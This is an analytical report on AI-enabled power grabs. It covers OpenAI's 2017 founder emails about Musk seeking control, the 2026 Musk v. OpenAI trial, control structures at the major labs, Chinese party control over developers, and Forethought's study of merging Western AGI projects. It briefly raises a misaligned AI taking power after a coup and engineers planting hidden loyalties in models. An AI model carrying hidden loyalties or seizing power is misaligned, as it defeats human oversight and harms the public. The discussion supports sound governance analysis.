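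Someone who used AI to seize power might not keep it. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant argues that a coup plotter would have to trust his AI to carry out the coup, and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control at the same time. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, the coup would have made it easier for the AI to take power too.

### The 2017 emails

OpenAI's founders argued about this danger long before anyone could have carried out such a coup. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* reports that Musk feared DeepMind could create an AI dictatorship. He had helped found OpenAI the year before as a counterweight to Google. By September 2017, two of his co-founders had the same fear about him.

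OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, so it chose what readers would see. But ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also quotes the central passage, from emails that came out in the court case.

In the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders agreed that they would need billions of dollars, and therefore a company that could take investors' money. Greg Brockman sketched a plan in which OpenAI would stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company making hardware as well as AI in 2018, and later turn into a "Government project (when: ??)". So at least one founder thought of the company as a step towards state control.

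Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half the shares. The board plan he proposed that September would have let him appoint four directors and given three seats to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members. On a board of 16, he would have a quarter of the votes.

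The plan had a serious flaw, because Musk could have kept his majority on the board for as long as he liked. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so once Musk had filled his four seats, his appointees could have stopped the board from growing.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them that he didn't want such control, but they had seen in the negotiations how much it mattered to him. They agreed with him that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, and so thought it foolish to choose a structure that would let Musk create one.

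In 2017, Elon Musk argued that Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman's greatest power was their ability to leave OpenAI. They disagreed, because once the company was on its way to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual. They were probably right, since OpenAI's staff helped get Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to resign, and that threat would be much weaker if AI could do their work.

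In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive and how AGI fitted into his political goals. They also blamed themselves for not pressing Musk about control, and said they had held back because they hoped to make money from their shares. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would give no more money until they committed to the nonprofit. He left the board in February 2018 and started xAI in 2023.

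### What the trial established

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming they had taken $38 million from him for a charity and then turned the charity into a business for their own profit. He wanted the court to remove both men and award about $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit.

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On 18 May all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* explains that he had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission. Musk said he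 would appeal, and SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) notes that a competition-law claim against OpenAI and Microsoft was still undecided.

Altman testified under oath that Musk had first asked for 90% of OpenAI's shares and had never accepted less than a majority. When the other founders asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said it might pass to his children, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk made ‘hair-raising’ demands for control of OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies* (2026). Musk offered to give up some power over time but would not commit to this in writing. Altman, who had worked with many start-ups, said that founders of successful companies rarely gave up control.

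Musk's side presented Altman as the danger. Musk told the court that an untrustworthy person in charge of AI would endanger the whole world (Geo News, *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker*, 2026). *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) describes testimony from former directors and executives about Altman's resistance to the board's oversight. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip review by an internal safety board. When asked, she said she did not think he had been telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

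Most of these witnesses had an interest in the outcome or a past quarrel with Musk or Altman. Musk owned a competitor that had led a bid to buy OpenAI's nonprofit six months after he sued. The emails are better evidence because they predate the lawsuit by years. They support the claim that Musk wanted control, and they record early doubts about Altman that his board later shared.

### How much depends on single people

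Musk now has even more control over SpaceX, which owns xAI, than he wanted over OpenAI. He has 85% of the votes, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*, and is chief executive and chairman.

| Leader | Votes | Who can dismiss him |
|---|---|---|
| Musk (xAI, through SpaceX) | 85% | Nobody, unless he agrees |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | About 60% | Nobody, unless he agrees |
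| Amodei (Anthropic) | One of seven in the founders' 50.1% block | The directors, most of whom the trust can elect |
| Altman (OpenAI) | No special votes | The directors, whom the Foundation appoints |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | No special votes | Google's executives |

Musk and Zuckerberg both hold shares with ten votes each, while the public's shares have one. If nobody else had ten-vote shares, a founder could outvote all other shareholders with about 9% of the company. SpaceX's rules also send shareholders' disputes to arbitration and limit their influence over board elections, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*.

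Large customers are a better check on Musk than shareholders are. The American government provides a fifth of SpaceX's revenue, and Semafor reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for three years to use its Colossus data centre. But the government also depends on Musk for rockets, and Anthropic depends on him for computers even though he sells a competing model. Musk has also made a military decision by himself. In 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his satellite internet service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

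Anthropic's seven founders each have one vote in the company that holds their special share, so Amodei needs the support of three of the other six, who include his sister, to win. If the founders can't reach a majority, the special share is voted the way the public votes, according to Lichtenberg. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, KSL reports, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder to capture the board in a single election.

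The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts the seven founders' shared control with Musk's concentrated power at SpaceX, but also describes the seven as a close-knit group that has stayed united since leaving OpenAI. Shared control should protect better against one founder who tries to take over than against a bad decision that all seven support.

Altman has no comparable block of votes, and his board has dismissed him once, though he returned five days later. Hassabis has less power over his company than any of the others. Alphabet owns it, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, though neither holds a majority alone.

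Voting power is also a poor guide to who could plant a hidden loyalty, so reforming the share structure would not be enough. An engineer with enough access to training could plant one without owning any shares, and a chief executive might not have the skill to do it alone. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues want developers to audit their models for hidden loyalties and enforce rules against misuse by their own people.

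### China's developers and the party

Most of China's frontier developers are private-sector companies. Liang Wenfeng controls both DeepSeek and the hedge fund that paid for it. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and Zhipu, which has several state-backed investors, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Private ownership protects Chinese AI companies from the state much less than it would in America. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to help the intelligence services, and no independent court would hear a company's objection. Companies with three or more Communist Party members are supposed to have a party branch. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director.

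The government also controls what the models may tell the public. Since August 2023, developers that offer generative AI to people in China have had to uphold "core socialist values", and services able to influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and be listed in an official register. These rules are stricter than any federal ones in America, but they mostly protect the party from the public and do nothing to stop the party from misusing AI.

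Company founders know that an autocratic government can punish them for offending it. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Days later they stopped the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group. It would have been the largest listing in history at that time. Ma has since given up control of Ant. Anthropic, by contrast, refused the Pentagon, sued it and won in one court, and its founders are still in charge.

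Chinese developers choose their own AI designs and compete hard on price, and several publish the weights of their best models. As long as they keep publishing them, Xi Jinping does not have exclusive access to the best Chinese AI. He could probably order it, though, and nobody in China could lawfully overrule him. When the legislature removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, only two of nearly 3,000 delegates voted against the change.

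AI would mainly help an autocrat keep power he already has. After Mao Zedong died in September 1976, his colleagues arrested his widow and her allies within a month, and two years later Deng Xiaoping was opening the economy. These changes were possible because soldiers and officials were willing to follow new leaders. AI that kept following a ruler's instructions after his death might prevent such changes.

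The Chinese Communist Party also has reason to be cautious, because it doesn't want a company or an AI system that it can't control. This gives it some interest in an agreement with America on dangerous systems, though not in one that would limit its power at home.

### Must a Western company lead?

Some argue that Western companies have to stay ahead of China, even at some risk, because if China reached AGI first, one autocratic party might dominate the world permanently. Amodei gives a version of this argument as his first reason for opposing a pause.

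Hypothetical figures show when the argument for racing works. Suppose that a Chinese victory would certainly mean lasting autocratic rule, and that careful Western development has a 5% chance of ending in a seizure of power at home. If racing cut the chance of a Chinese victory from 30% to 10%, it would cut the total chance of autocracy from 33.5% to 14.5%. This large benefit would disappear only if secrecy, emergency powers and haste raised the risk at home from 5% to about 26%.

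If China is further behind, racing might cut its chance of winning only from 10% to 5%. The total chance of autocracy would then fall from 14.5% to just under 10%, but that benefit would disappear if the danger at home rose to 10%. These calculations leave out accidents and misalignment, which racing would probably make more likely.

The argument is therefore strongest if China is close behind, yet the American treasury secretary thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. It also depends on the leader keeping its lead, and a Western lead does little good if China can steal the model weights. In July 2017 Musk sent his colleagues an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI, and wrote that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop".

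Even if the argument succeeds, it supports a lead for the West, not for a company in particular. An American project or an alliance of democracies could also keep China in second place. Anyone who wants a company to lead still has to show that it would be faster or safer than those alternatives.

People can also use fear of a rival to gain control for themselves. In January 2018 Musk told OpenAI's founders that they were certain to fail against Google without dramatic action. He proposed, among other remedies, a major expansion of AI at Tesla, his car company. OpenAI says he wanted OpenAI to merge into Tesla. Brockman answered that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", so they should put more effort into safety.

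### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether merging the Western developers would reduce any of these risks. Forethought, a research organisation that also published the report on AI-enabled coups, calls the study a rough note and its conclusion a guess.

A merger would end most of the racing between Western companies, although teams inside the new project might still compete. Forethought expects this benefit to be smaller than it looks, because regulators could restrain separate companies and rivals have reasons to examine each other's models and publish safety research.

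It is harder to predict how a single Western project would affect the race with China. Pooling the West's chips could lengthen its lead and leave more time for a pause. But China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the West by blockading Taiwan. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If politicians had set it up to beat China, they would find it harder to stop at the crucial moment.

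A single project would have fewer systems to defend and the government's full protection, but it would also attract heavier and earlier attacks. Some weaknesses increase with the number of projects and others with the number of people and buildings, so one very large project could have more of the second kind than several small ones. Forethought concludes that a merger would do more to stop less capable thieves from stealing the model weights than to stop China, which would have the strongest motive to try harder.

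The study's strongest argument against merging is that it could concentrate power. A merger would remove the competitors with the skill and motive to expose a hidden loyalty. Insiders could keep the best systems for themselves, since no rival would be selling something similar. The project would also work closely with the White House, and a president would have more time to supervise one project than to supervise each of several companies.

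Designers could try to limit a single project's power by forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in the media, and by letting private companies adapt and sell its models. But Forethought points out that these limits would be matters of policy. A company with competitors loses customers if it stops selling its best models, but a monopoly could abandon its rules without that loss.

Forethought's best guess is that merging projects is "probably net bad" because of the concentration of power, but it says that nobody should be very confident either way. It thinks that how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are. Its guess also depends on how dangerous misalignment is. Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many researchers' estimates, and admits that a higher figure might change its answer.

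The study described regulating the harmful side of competition between Western companies as "pretty feasible", but events since 2024 have weakened that assumption, as American developers still have no binding limit on their pace. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, however, supports the study's argument about the dangers of concentrated power. Officials could punish Anthropic for refusing, but they couldn't simply order it to obey. In a merged project under government direction, an order might have been enough.

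Forethought doesn't think a merger is inevitable. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two developers can split the sales and both cover their costs. To keep one company from getting too far ahead, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader might also have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power, which also counts improvements in method. In the racing model, though, a smaller lead makes developers less careful, so a rule that guards against a seizure of power could increase the risk of an accident.

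### Several companies, several openings

The usual reply is that several badly governed companies give someone trying to seize power several chances. A ruler, an owner or a group of engineers would need to take control of only one developer with powerful enough AI, and could choose the one with the weakest controls.

Suppose a single project has a 10% chance of an attempted takeover, and no one could stop it. If five companies each had the same 10% chance and no one stopped those attempts either, the chance of at least one takeover would be 41%. To reduce that chance to 10%, the other companies and the government would have to defeat about four in five attempts. With ten companies, they would have to defeat about nine in ten.

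Whether rival companies could help stop a plot to seize power depends on how evenly matched the developers are. A company whose models are only a few months behind the leader's might detect the plot and help the government resist it. If the leader's AI was improving itself much faster than anyone else's, rivals might not be able to help. The public would then face the risk of a plot at any of five companies, without the protection that competition is supposed to give.

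Rival companies could also all be compromised at once. Several rent computers from the same few suppliers, so a plotter inside one supplier might reach more than one company. Five companies might all accept the same unlawful order if the president threatened to exclude each from government work. A single well-run project with independent inspectors, divided control over its model weights and a competent legislature could be better protected against such abuse than five companies that each have an owner nobody can dismiss.

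The invented figures are also the same for every developer, as if all were equally well governed. If four of the five had only a 1% chance of a takeover and the fifth had 10%, the total would be about 14%, most of it from the fifth. Improving the controls at the worst company would then lower the total far more than merging the other four. A regulator could start by requiring inspections of training at every frontier developer, including those that have made no commitments.

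Forethought suggests two intermediate designs. In one, a central project would do only the basic training and safety testing, and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. In the other, several companies would continue to build AI, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. That body could refuse approval to a developer whose owner kept outsiders away from the training. But a president would have a reason to take control of the body, because controlling its members would mean deciding which companies could advance.
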